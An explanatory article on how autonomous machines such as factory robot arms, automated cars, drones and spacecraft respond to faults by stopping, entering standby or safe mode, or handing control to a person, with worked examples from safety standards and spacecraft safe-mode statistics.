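# Safe Stops, Standby and Handover to an Operator in Autonomous Machines

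## What it means for an autonomous machine to fail safely

Autonomous machines carry out physical tasks without a person directing each movement. Industrial robots weld and stack, spacecraft keep their antennas pointed at Earth, drones survey fields and automated vehicles carry passengers through traffic. Eventually, each machine encounters a fault in its hardware or software, or a situation its designers did not plan for. Engineers provide three basic responses. The machine can stop, it can suspend its task and wait in a protected standby state, still powered and able to receive commands, or it can pass control to a person authorized to take it. A machine fails safely when the response leaves no more risk than its designers and regulators have accepted.

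The right response to a fault, such as the loss of a main sensor, depends more on what the machine is doing at the time than on the fault itself.

### One fault in four machines

If the laser scanner covering the floor around a factory robot arm fails, the control system can no longer detect whether somebody has walked within reach. Nearly all of the danger from an arm on a fixed base comes from its own movement, so the control system brakes the joints and holds them. Production halts, which costs money, but an arm at rest seldom hurts anyone. It can still do harm if it is pinning a person against a fixture, or if the gripper loses power along with the motors and drops its load.

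A car that stopped just as abruptly on a motorway would be standing in front of fast traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, gives two examples of cars that have to keep driving after a fault. In the first, a radar failure means that the automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits) can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. If the design relies on a person in the driver's seat, the system issues a takeover request, which signals that this person must resume driving. It then drives on for several seconds, at falling speed, while the person gets ready. In the second example, the design relies on nobody, and a freeway vehicle with a system failure leaves the active lanes before it stops.

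A small multirotor drone that loses its satellite-navigation receiver has even fewer safe options. Its rotors hold it up, so cutting the motors would make it fall. Gyroscopes and a pressure sensor will usually keep it level and at a steady height, but it will drift with the wind, and the battery limits how long it can hover. It needs a controlled descent, or a pilot who can see it and fly it down.

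A spacecraft works out which way it is pointing with a star tracker, a camera that observes the stars. If the tracker fails in open space, the spacecraft cannot stop in any useful sense, and its motion usually endangers nobody. The danger is to the spacecraft itself, because if its solar panels turn away from the Sun, the batteries drain and the equipment freezes, and no technician can reach it. The onboard computer therefore puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a standby state in which it switches off nonessential equipment, finds the Sun with simpler sensors and waits for commands from the ground.

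### Does the hazard fall when the machine stops?

A safe state is a condition whose remaining risk people judge acceptable and which the machine can hold until someone acts. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, quotes a shorter definition, a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which also requires someone to decide what counts as unreasonable. The requirement that the machine can hold the state rules out a hovering drone, whose risk is low only until the battery runs down.

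A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by going to a safe state, usually by stopping. *Real-Time Systems*, Kopetz's textbook on computers that control physical processes, gives the example of railway signalling. When the system detects a failure, it can set every signal to red to stop the trains. A fail-operational machine keeps performing its essential function after a fault, because stopping at once would be dangerous. Kopetz's example is an aeroplane's flight control system, which has no safe state in mid-air and must keep providing at least a minimal service.

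A fail-safe design is enough if stopping the machine reduces the hazard. Otherwise, the machine has to be fail-operational, at least for a time. Kopetz concludes that fail-safety is a property of the machine being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. The same computer could run a conveyor belt or a helicopter, but no programming can make it safe for the helicopter to shut down in midair.

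Whether a machine is designed to be fail-safe or fail-operational also affects where the engineering effort goes. A fail-safe design depends above all on detection coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the machine's monitoring detects, which Kopetz says should be close to one. A common aid is the watchdog, a separate device that checks for a periodic signal from the main computer. If the signal does not arrive in time, the watchdog forces the machine into its safe state, so a computer crash interrupts work without making the machine unsafe. Fail-operational designs also need fault detection, but they must have a backup to switch to, such as a second computer or power supply.

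For a car, the answer to the test can change during a single trip. Stopping removes most of the hazard at walking pace in a car park, but on a motorway it may not do so until the car has reached the shoulder. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on fail-operational vehicle electronics, therefore requires certain systems to keep working after a single failure for long enough to hand control to a driver or manoeuvre the vehicle into a safe state. Such a car is fail-operational for a limited period and fail-safe after that. In a spacecraft, the answer depends on the function, since the science camera can shut down but the power supply must keep running.

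An autonomous machine can keep operating at reduced capacity after a fault. SAE International describes a driverless car with a faulty brake caliper that pulls it to the left. The system detects the deviation, corrects for it and drives on in a reduced "limp-home" mode until it can stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which reviews research on such degraded driving, concludes that behaviour after a fault cannot be described as simply operational or non-operational. It also finds that designers generally do not plan the sensing, computing, network, power and actuation hardware for these reduced missions as a whole. This is a practical weakness because a spare computer cannot stop a car whose brakes lost power at the same moment as the main computer.

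Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, offer a mathematical form for what it means to hold a safe state. They describe a vehicle by its state x (position and speed, for instance), a control input u (steering and braking) and a mode σ, such as "all sensors working" or "radar lost". The next state is f_σ(x, u). Each mode has a set of safe states, those that satisfy a requirement such as "no collision". Membership of that set is not enough, because a car can be clear of every obstacle now and unable to avoid one two seconds from now. The review therefore uses a smaller set, called control-invariant:

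for every x in the set, there is a permitted u such that f_σ(x, u) is also in the set.

From any state in the safe set, at least one command keeps the vehicle in the set at the next step, so the vehicle can remain there indefinitely. This guarantee covers only the hazards included in the model. For example, a car parked in a traffic lane easily meets the condition if the model leaves out drivers approaching from behind.

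A fault can put a vehicle outside this set without any change in its motion. Ignoring reaction time, a car at 130 km/h that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 130 metres, to stop. If its radar detects obstacles up to 200 metres ahead, it can stop for any stationary one. If the radar fails and the remaining camera is reliable only to 60 metres, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that range is √(2 × 5 × 60), about 24.5 m/s or 88 km/h. The car has to lose about a third of its speed before it is safe in this sense again, which is a good reason to slow down while waiting for the driver.

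### Stopping, standby and handover

Three questions tell the responses apart: what stays powered, who holds control, and what must happen before work resumes.

| Response | What stays powered | Who holds control | Before work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Varies: in some stops the motors lose power, in others they stay live and hold position | Nobody commands movement; brakes or a safety function keep the machine still | The cause must go away; usually a person then resets and restarts the machine |
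| Standby | Computer, monitoring, communications and whatever keeps the machine intact | The machine, with a reduced set of functions, until a command arrives | An authorised operator finds the cause and commands a return to work |
| Handover | Everything the person needs in order to take over, and the automation until they have done so | The machine at first, then the person | Work may never pause; the person switches the automation back on when conditions allow |

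Industrial standards further divide stops into categories based on when the motors lose power. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems, uses "stand-by mode" for a system that is on but giving no control output. The person is still driving, so this is not a safe state that the machine holds by itself.

It is easy to misjudge who holds control, because a person can help a machine without taking it over. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. There is no handover, because the automated driving system performs the whole driving task throughout. If the assistant had steered the car around the bag from a distance, that would have been remote driving, and control would have passed to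 the assistant.

### From detection to recovery

All of these responses depend on the same steps: detecting the fault, choosing a response, carrying it out, holding the safe state, and recovering. The sequence can be no more reliable than its least reliable step.

Detection has to be fast as well as complete. Kopetz puts the acceptable delay at about the sampling period of the fastest critical control loop, the interval at which the computer reads its sensors and corrects the machine. A dead sensor is easy to detect because its signal disappears. It is much harder to detect that software is misreading an unfamiliar scene from a working camera. Aslam (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, argues that earlier fail-operational designs mostly addressed deterministic control systems and lacked the monitoring that AI-based perception needs. Aslam proposes running two monitors while the car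 drives, one for function and one for anomalies, which trigger a reconfiguration or a degraded drive to a stop. Zheng and colleagues find the same divide across the literature, with formal guarantees typical for physical hazards, while protection against unfamiliar inputs still relies heavily on empirical testing.

According to Zheng and colleagues, most designs for handling internal faults are reactive. The system waits until it has observed or reliably inferred the fault, then applies a policy fixed in advance. Some policies correct the normal controller's commands so that the task can continue. Others end the trip in a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Proactive planning suits uncertainty about other road users. If a neighbouring car might cut in, the planner picks an initial path from which it can respond to either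 outcome, and commits to a response later. Reactive methods are simpler, but their guarantees hold only if the diagnosis is correct. If the monitoring misses a fault or mistakes it for another, the system does not respond or responds wrongly.

The part of a machine that fails may be the part that should carry out the safe response. Sources disagree on what should perform the manoeuvre that brings a vehicle to its minimal risk condition. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, one ISO document assigns it to the automated driving system, another names no actor, and one research design gives it to a separate system. SAE International places a last resort outside the automated driving system. If a catastrophic failure disables that system, or the person in the driver's seat never answers the takeover request, a function of the vehicle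 itself can bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

To stay in the safe state, the machine then needs brakes that hold on a slope without power, or a battery that lasts until recovery. Recovery requires a person who knows why the machine stopped, because clearing the alarm without fixing the fault starts the same sequence again. It can also involve a different response from the one that stopped the machine. In an example from SAE International, a campus delivery vehicle parks at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard.

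### Levels of driving automation

For road vehicles, SAE International sorts automation into six levels according to who drives and who responds when something goes wrong. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but with either system the driver must constantly watch the road and supervise. Under UNECE's rule for Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible, and the car comes to a complete stop if the driver ignores its warnings. At Level 3 the automated driving system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat becomes the fallback user, who may look away but must respond to a takeover request or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls this receptivity and distinguishes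 it from monitoring, because people can notice a fire alarm without having watched it. At Level 4 nobody needs to watch or respond, and the system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself even if the occupant is asleep. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere and at any time, except in conditions that no human driver could manage.

These levels describe roles that the manufacturer assigns, not performance. A driver who neglects to supervise a Level 2 system is still the driver in SAE International's terms. An occasional automatic stop does not raise the level either. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but it stays at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee this everywhere within its domain, and its safety case still depends on a person, who is allowed not to watch.

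Carmakers have found Level 3 hard to sell. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. It attributes this to a price of €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that worked on few roads and often switched itself off, and to the liability that passes to the manufacturer while the system drives. Other carmakers still plan to introduce such systems. Ford plans a Level 3 system for 2028 that will require drivers to retake control when prompted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors will start with an eyes-off system on that model. Waymo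 has offered Level 4 taxi rides since 2020, and no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

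## Stops and monitored standstill in robots

Stopping a robot arm on a fixed base removes most of the danger only if the arm comes to rest before a person can reach it, stays where it stopped, and does not restart while anyone is inside the cell, the safeguarded area around the arm. Whether a design meets these conditions depends largely on what happens to the motors' power supply.

### Stop categories and drive functions

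IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control. In a category 1 stop, the control system uses the motors to brake the machine and cuts the power once the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on.

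The drive, the electronic unit that supplies power to a motor, carries out these stops through safety functions defined in another standard, IEC 61800-5-2. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurance institutions, matches the functions to the stop categories as follows.

| Stop category | Drive function | Sequence | At standstill |
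|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | The drive immediately stops supplying power that could turn the motor | No torque, and nothing monitors the position |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | The drive brakes the motor, then activates safe torque off | No torque, and nothing monitors the position |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The drive brakes the motor, then activates safe operating stop (SOS) | The motor holds its position under power, and a safety function monitors it |

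A common type of drive, the frequency inverter, turns a motor by switching transistors in a timed pattern, which creates a rotating magnetic field. One way to achieve safe torque off is to block the pulses that trigger the transistors. Without these pulses there is no rotating field and the motor cannot drive the machine, but a motor that is already turning will coast. Even with safe torque off active, a fault in the power electronics can make a stationary motor jerk briefly. This is harmless for most machines, but Werner and colleagues warn that even a small movement can injure fingers on a milling machine where somebody clamps the tool by hand, and a mechanical brake may be necessary.

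Monitored standstill uses a drive function called safe operating stop. The motor stays under position control and resists outside forces, while the safety function checks that it does not move more than a set amount from where it stopped. If it does, the drive responds with safe torque off. Safe operating stop suits a machine tool when an operator has to measure a half-finished workpiece, since cutting the power could shift the axis and ruin the measurement. The machine can then carry on from the same position.

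### When the braking fails

Categories 1 and 2 depend on the drive to brake the motor, and the drive may be the part that has failed. The standard allows several versions of safe stop 1, which differ in how soon they detect a braking failure. The time-controlled version starts braking and activates safe torque off after a fixed delay, without checking whether the motor is slowing down. The ramp-monitored version checks the deceleration throughout and can cut the torque as soon as it goes outside set limits.

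Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s normally brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.5 seconds, while the time-controlled function cuts the torque after 0.6 seconds. In a successful stop, the arm travels 0.25 metres. If the braking fails and the arm keeps its speed, it travels 0.6 metres before it loses torque, and then it coasts. According to Werner and colleagues, the worst case is that the drive accelerates the motor during the delay. They consider ramp monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if it became unbalanced and the drive accelerated it.

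Monitoring detects the failure but does not supply the missing braking force. In every inverter-controlled drive that Werner and colleagues knew of in 2019, a single channel with no backup powered the motor. If that channel fails, usually the only response left is to cut the torque and let the motor coast. These functions are therefore fail-safe but not fail-operational, and they are safe only if a machine without power is safe. Calender rolls, heavy rollers that press material into sheets, are not safe without power if people work close to the gap between them. The rolls have to brake even when the drive cannot brake them, so designers may need to add a mechanical brake or a separate electrical one.

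A power cut raises the same problem even when the machine has no fault. Some inverters feed their control electronics from an internal circuit that still holds charge when the mains supply fails, and they can recover energy from the slowing motor, which is often enough for a controlled stop. If the control electronics draw their power from the mains instead, the drive needs a backup supply to brake or hold a load. A safe stop 2 function does not help in this case because it needs the same electronics.

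### Emergency, protective and normal stops

Stop categories describe what happens to the power. The safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also distinguishes stops by what triggers them and what they are for. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-1:2025), covers the robot itself, which the standard treats as an incomplete machine. The second part, also titled *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2:2025), covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces, the program and the safeguards around the cell. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as the first major revision since 2011. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that applies them can therefore presume that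 its product meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

An emergency stop needs a single human action, such as pressing a red button. It must work in every operating mode, take priority over all other functions and stop the dangerous movement as quickly as possible without creating new hazards. It must be a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which end with power to the motors cut off. The choice depends on how the machine behaves. If it would coast for too long without power, controlled braking (category 1) is better, even though it keeps the motors powered briefly.

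A protective stop starts automatically when someone opens a gate, steps on a pressure mat or breaks the beam of a light curtain, so it does not rely on anyone noticing danger. Werner and colleagues give examples in which opening a guard leads to safe stop 1 and others in which it leads to safe stop 2, so the motors may or may not keep their power.

A normal stop serves routine purposes, such as ending a shift. The new edition makes it a safety function because it can also cause harm, for example if the gripper releases its load. IBF Solutions adds that the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. An operator who has a convenient way to halt production has less reason to use the emergency stop to do so.

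A protective stop can bring a robot arm to rest, and monitored standstill then keeps it there under power while a person works beside it. Mitsubishi Electric explains that the 2025 edition classes monitored standstill as a conditional function, required only in certain applications, such as those where people and robots share a space. The emergency stop and the protective stop are mandatory.

ISO 10218-2 also specifies how reliable each function has to be, using performance levels from a to e. Each step up requires a lower probability of dangerous failure per hour. The default is level c for an emergency stop and the stricter level d for a protective stop. The protective stop has the stricter level because a worker who walks through a light curtain several times an hour relies on it each time, while an emergency stop is a backup for dangers that the other measures have missed. Designers may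 not use an emergency stop as a substitute for those measures.

Before this edition, the standard required level d and a specified control architecture for nearly all safety functions. Designers may now depart from a default level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. ISO lists the annex that contains the levels as normative, so it is part of the requirements, although IBF Solutions describes it as informative, meaning guidance only. The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and level b is usually enough for these.

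### Reset and restart

An emergency stop command stays active until somebody resets the device that issued it. They have to do this at the device itself, after checking from there that the danger zone is clear. Resetting only removes the block on movement, and the robot stays still until somebody deliberately gives a separate start command.

A light curtain detects a person crossing it, but once that person is inside the cell, nothing interrupts the beams and the control system can't distinguish the occupied cell from an empty one. A restart interlock therefore has to keep the robot stopped after an interruption until somebody outside has confirmed, by pressing reset, that everyone has left. The reset should not also start the robot, because one hasty action would then both declare the cell empty and set the arm in motion.

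In the design method of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard ISO 13855 on where to place safeguards, the designer determines whether a person could stand completely inside the safeguarded space. If so, the design needs further protection against an unexpected reset or restart. One solution is to add sensors that detect people inside the space. Without them, the designer has to position the reset and start controls so that nobody can reach them from inside, whether over, through, around or under the safeguard. Otherwise someone could step through a light curtain, reach back to the button and start the robot while standing next to it.

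Other events could also start a robot unexpectedly. Switching from manual to automatic mode must not set off any movement, and neither should the return of power after an outage. The Slovak standards office (ÚNMS SR, 2025) lists the clause on the restart interlock among those in ISO 10218-1 that address the EU's requirements on power-supply failure.

### Work inside the cell

Fences and light curtains protect people who stay outside the robot's work area. Workers sometimes have to go in to teach the robot a new path, clear a jam or repair a part, and a few of these jobs require the robot to move while they are inside. The ordinary safeguard must be suspended during such work because it would otherwise stop the robot immediately. If the machine has no approved mode for the job, workers have a reason to bypass the safeguard themselves.

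Werner and colleagues describe what the EU's Machinery Directive requires of an approved mode. A selector that locks in each position, or an access code, disables automatic operation. The robot moves only while the worker keeps a control pressed, and only under restrictions such as low speed or short steps. The 2025 robot standard defines reduced speed as no more than 250 mm/s. At that speed the arm moves 125 mm in half a second, which gives a person some chance to step back.

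The worker usually carries an enabling switch, which allows the robot to move but does not start it. The robot can move only while the worker holds a three-stage switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. A two-stage switch does not stop the robot when squeezed harder, so the machine needs an emergency stop button close by. ISO 10218 also requires a single point of control, so that a second control station cannot move the robot in the meantime.

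Automatic sequences can cause unexpected movement even when nobody presses a button. A sensor may detect that a part has arrived in the fixture, and the program then starts the next step. A technician who reaches into the fixture can trip the same sensor by accident. The directive therefore requires that touching a sensor cannot start any dangerous function in these special modes. Designers can check this from the circuit diagram or by triggering the sensors on the finished machine.

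None of the stop functions is sufficient for repairs. Blocking the transistor pulses prevents the motor from turning but may leave high voltage at its terminals, so pressing the emergency stop does not make the wiring safe to touch. The technician has to disconnect the machine from its energy sources with a switch that can be locked in the off position. If several people work on the machine at once, each should be able to fit a personal lock, so that nobody can restore the power while a colleague is still inside. Capacitors, springs, pressurised fluid and raised parts can hold energy even after the machine is disconnected, so it also needs a safe means of releasing that energy.

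These requirements reflect the dangers that designers and regulators expect, including defeated safeguards, unexpected start-up and work close to moving parts. They don't show how often each danger causes injuries.

### How far away the sensor has to be

A protective stop works only if the robot comes to rest before the person reaches the hazard zone. The distance this requires, called the separation distance in ISO 13855, is measured from the point where the safeguard detects the person to the nearest edge of that zone. For a fixed robot, the hazard zone covers the whole range of its moving parts, not just the arm's current position.

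The basic calculation multiplies walking speed by time. A person who approaches at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres while a robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop. The 2024 edition adds two allowances, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, explains:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, K the approach speed and T the overall response time. D_DS is the distance that a part of the body can move past the safeguard before the safeguard responds, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use. K is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. A designer who gets a result above 500 mm with the higher speed may recalculate with the lower one, but must then use at least 500 mm. S must always be at least 100 mm.

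T starts when the safeguard detects the person, not when the brakes engage. It includes the response time of the sensor and the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. If the 0.5 seconds in the example include only the mechanical stop, and the sensor and controls need another 0.1 seconds, T is at least 0.6 seconds and the person moves 0.96 metres in that time. Pilz says that designers who measure T instead of calculating it must use the highest of ten measurements.

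The reaching allowance can matter more than the stopping time. A scanner that looks horizontally across the floor detects legs, but a person can lean over the detection zone with an outstretched arm. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, from another sensor maker, gives a fixed allowance of 1,200 mm for this arrangement. The example now becomes:

S = (1,600 × 0.6) + 1,200 + Z = 2,160 mm + Z

The scanner therefore has to detect people nearly 2.2 metres from the hazard zone, even before adding Z. The robot's own stopping time accounts for 0.8 metres of this. Slowing the robot reduces only the first term, not the allowance for reaching. If halving its speed also halves the 0.5-second stop, the separation distance falls by 0.4 metres.

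For an upright light curtain, the allowance depends on the curtain's height and the spacing of its beams. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that the 2024 edition determines the allowance by considering reach over, through and under the curtain. Newer sensors that monitor a volume of space need further adaptation. *3D detection zone* (2026), from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, gives a worked example.

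If the hazard itself travels, as with a mobile robot, the calculation needs another term, S_M, for the distance the machine covers before it stops. Take a mobile robot that drives at 1 m/s, responds after 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to rest over 0.5 seconds. It covers 100 mm before braking and 250 mm while braking, so S_M is 350 mm. Pilz's formula gives the same result for a robot at constant speed:

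S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² = 1,000 × 0.6 − 1,000 × 0.25 = 350 mm

Here v₀ is the starting speed, d the deceleration and t_m the braking time. For a robot that may still be accelerating when the person appears, Pilz adds half the acceleration times the square of the control system's response time to the distance. By elementary mechanics, the distance should be somewhat longer still, because the robot also starts braking from a higher speed.

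These calculations apply to people who walk or reach, because ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.8 metres in 0.6 seconds, nearly twice as far as the formula allows for. Standards for particular machines take precedence over ISO 13855. ISO 10218-2 has its own binding annex on separation distance for speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops according to how close a person is.

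Another approach, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. IBF Solutions distinguishes a body part that the robot pushes aside from one that it clamps. Stopping the robot is not enough to free a clamped hand, because an arm that holds its position under power resists being pushed away, and brakes may hold it just as firmly once the power is off. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore cover how to move a robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do to free somebody.

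### Arms that sag and robots that fall

The simplest hazard created by cutting the power is an arm or load falling under gravity. The joint that lifts it has to produce torque even when nothing moves. Since an emergency stop always ends with the power off, Werner and colleagues call mechanical brakes indispensable on such axes. Springs usually press the brake shut, and electricity, compressed air or hydraulics holds it open, so the brake closes when its supply fails.

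If a brake takes a moment to grip, the arm can sag. In free fall, a load would drop about 12 mm in 50 milliseconds and almost 200 mm in 200 milliseconds (½gt²). Gear friction reduces the drop, but a few millimetres can be enough to crush a finger between a tool and a fixture. In normal operation, the drive can prevent the sag by holding the load until the brake has closed, but it may be unable to do so during a sudden power failure.

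A worn brake can go unnoticed while the motor holds the axis in place, so the brake needs regular tests. Werner and colleagues recommend that the motor push against the closed brake with 1.3 times the greatest load torque while the control system checks whether the axis moves. They also recommend a moving test at least once a year, in which the control system cuts the motor torque, applies the brake and measures how far the axis travels before it stops. A brake with a hardened lining can pass the static test and still take too long to stop a moving load.

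Brakes solve the problem for an arm on a fixed base, because a locked arm cannot move. They are much less help to a humanoid or other legged robot that has to balance. If a category 0 stop removes the torque from its legs, they fold. If brakes lock every joint in the middle of a step, the robot can topple as a rigid body. Monitored standstill is also difficult, because the robot stays upright by constantly moving its joints, and a function that cuts the torque whenever a joint moves too far could make it fall.

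A category 1 stop comes closest to a solution. The robot would sit or kneel under control and lose power only once it could no longer fall. Until then, its motors, battery and balance sensors have to keep working, so the robot must be fail-operational for a few seconds, like a car that has to reach the shoulder. This kind of stop does not help if the fault is in one of those parts. Even a successful stop may be unsafe if somebody is standing where the robot needs to kneel.

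A fall also changes the separation distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land with its head about 1.7 metres from its feet. If the fall takes a second, a person walking towards the robot covers another 1.6 metres, so the two could meet even if they were more than 3 metres apart when the stop began. ISO 13855 has no formula for this because it excludes gravity falls.

ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, leaves a similar gap. It covers a manipulator mounted on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement. The arms of a warehouse humanoid could therefore meet the standard while its walking and balance fall outside it. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for dynamically stable robots, which need continuous control to stay upright. ISO 10218-1 also excludes medical robots, including surgical ones, and robots to which the public has access.

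## Safe mode in spacecraft

Safe mode is the fullest form of protected standby because a spacecraft may have to keep its essential systems working for weeks, while a legged robot only has to keep its motors and sensors working for the few seconds it needs to sit down. The spacecraft may have to wait this long because engineers on Earth may not yet know that anything is wrong and then need time to find the cause.

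### Entering safe mode

Onboard software compares measurements, such as temperatures and voltages, with preset thresholds. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes how this works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Some monitors have a persistence filter, which triggers a response only after several abnormal readings in a row. This prevents a momentary glitch from interrupting the mission and gives other monitors time to detect the fault first. If the software has a specific remedy for the fault, the spacecraft may be able to keep working. Safe mode is the general response to faults that operators on the ground need to diagnose.

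The software first cancels the stored command sequence, which schedules the spacecraft's activities for weeks at a time. It switches off the instruments and other nonessential equipment, then turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature stable and, if it runs on solar power, points its panels at the Sun. Finally, it sets up a radio link, usually through a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth without precise pointing. Such antennas have a very low data rate. Cassini, which orbited Saturn, sent 5 bits per second in safe mode, so 1,000 characters of plain text would have taken almost half an hour.

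Sometimes a spacecraft cannot both protect its hardware and maintain its radio link. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to design practice, ranks hardware safety first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. Receiving comes before transmitting because engineers may be able to repair a silent spacecraft by sending it commands, but they cannot repair one that can transmit but not receive.

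If the supply voltage collapses, the main computer shuts down and cannot run the safe-mode software, so the power system has to act first. On Cassini, it isolated all three generators, disconnected nonessential equipment and restored power to the essential units. The computer then reconnected the working generators and started safe mode.

A broken receiver is harder to detect, because a spacecraft also receives nothing when nobody has sent a command. Cassini had a countdown timer, set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived. If the timer reached zero, the software assumed a fault, entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for the ground team to make contact. It then swapped the radio units in stages, with a pause of five to seven hours after each stage. After almost six days it switched to the backup computer and began again, and it would have continued until a command got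 through.

### Holding the safe state

JPL requires a spacecraft to remain safe and able to receive commands for at least two weeks after a fault. The period depends on how often the ground team makes contact. According to JPL design rules reproduced in NASA's software handbook, one missed contact should not create an emergency.

The rules also require the spacecraft to tolerate a further fault while it waits, because an operator's mistake may have triggered safe mode and the hardware could still fail later. Morgan, for example, lists six safe-mode entries for Cassini between 1998 and 2010. Operators caused two of them by leaving items out of command sequences, and cosmic rays caused another two. An oversensitive software setting and a misaligned backup star tracker caused the others.

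Safe mode must be harmless when a false alarm triggers it, and the software must not restart a cancelled sequence by itself. The ground team is responsible for diagnosing the fault. JPL generally reserves automatic responses for faults that need action within two weeks or that the ground team cannot practically handle. Some faults need action within minutes. If a valve on Cassini had stuck open while the fuel tanks were being pressurised, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

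A spacecraft can be lost if its safe mode does not work. NASA attributes the loss of its Lewis spacecraft directly to a technically flawed safe mode, which the operators had trusted even though it was unproven. After Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all the identical copies of its file system at once. If the computer had needed those files to enter safe mode while the orbiter was skimming the Martian atmosphere to slow down, this common-cause failure could have ended the mission.

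### Recovery by the ground team

Basilio describes the recovery plan for Galileo, a Jupiter probe launched in 1989. The team first confirmed that the spacecraft was in safe mode and corrected anything that still threatened it. They then determined its exact state, found the cause of the fault, and repaired the fault or worked around it. Finally, they reconfigured the spacecraft for a chosen point in its schedule and restarted the command sequence.

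Galileo's first recovery from safe mode, in 1990, took 23 days, partly because safe mode had turned the spacecraft towards the Sun. Few suitable guide stars were available in that orientation, so the team could not quickly re-establish exactly which way it was pointing. Another recovery, in 1991, took 31 days, including 13 to restart one of the two main computers. When the same fault occurred in the other computer, telemetry disappeared because the software did not connect the backup to the transmitter, and engineers initially blamed a ground station.

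As the Galileo team gained experience with this fault, they cut the computer restart from 13 days to seven. Before the spacecraft flew past the asteroid Gaspra, they prepared commands in case the fault recurred and aimed to complete the whole recovery in 40 hours. This was feasible because they knew the likely fault, how the spacecraft would respond automatically and what state it had to reach. They had decided against writing a complete script for every possible fault, because there were too many combinations and a repair could make the prepared commands useless.

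Cassini's engineers had to shorten recovery because, after the spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004, it needed three course corrections on each loop, and a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned route. They added a response that switched to the high-gain antenna an hour after safe mode began. Morgan reports that this raised the data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second, so the team could diagnose a fault much sooner.

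### How often safe mode happens and how long it lasts

The best statistics come from a database of 240 safe-mode entries on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, which Imken and colleagues at JPL compiled from several space centres. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted Weibull distributions to the times between events and to the recovery times. Reliability engineers often use this distribution because it can describe a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant. The probability that an event has happened by time t is:

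F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

The scale θ is the time by which about 63% of events have happened. The event rate stays constant over time if the shape β is 1, falls if β is less than 1 and rises if β is greater than 1.

For the time between events, β is 0.867 and θ is 228 days. The chance of a safe-mode entry within 200 days of the previous one, or of the start of the mission, is therefore:

F(200) = 1 − exp[−(200/228)^0.867] ≈ 1 − exp(−0.893) ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

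The mean time between events is about 245 days, but half of the intervals in this model are shorter than 150 days, because a few long quiet periods raise the mean. Since β is below 1, the event rate falls as time passes without an event, and is about a third lower after 200 days than after 10. Combining data from more and less reliable spacecraft can produce the same pattern even if each has a constant rate, so the decline does not prove that individual spacecraft become more reliable.

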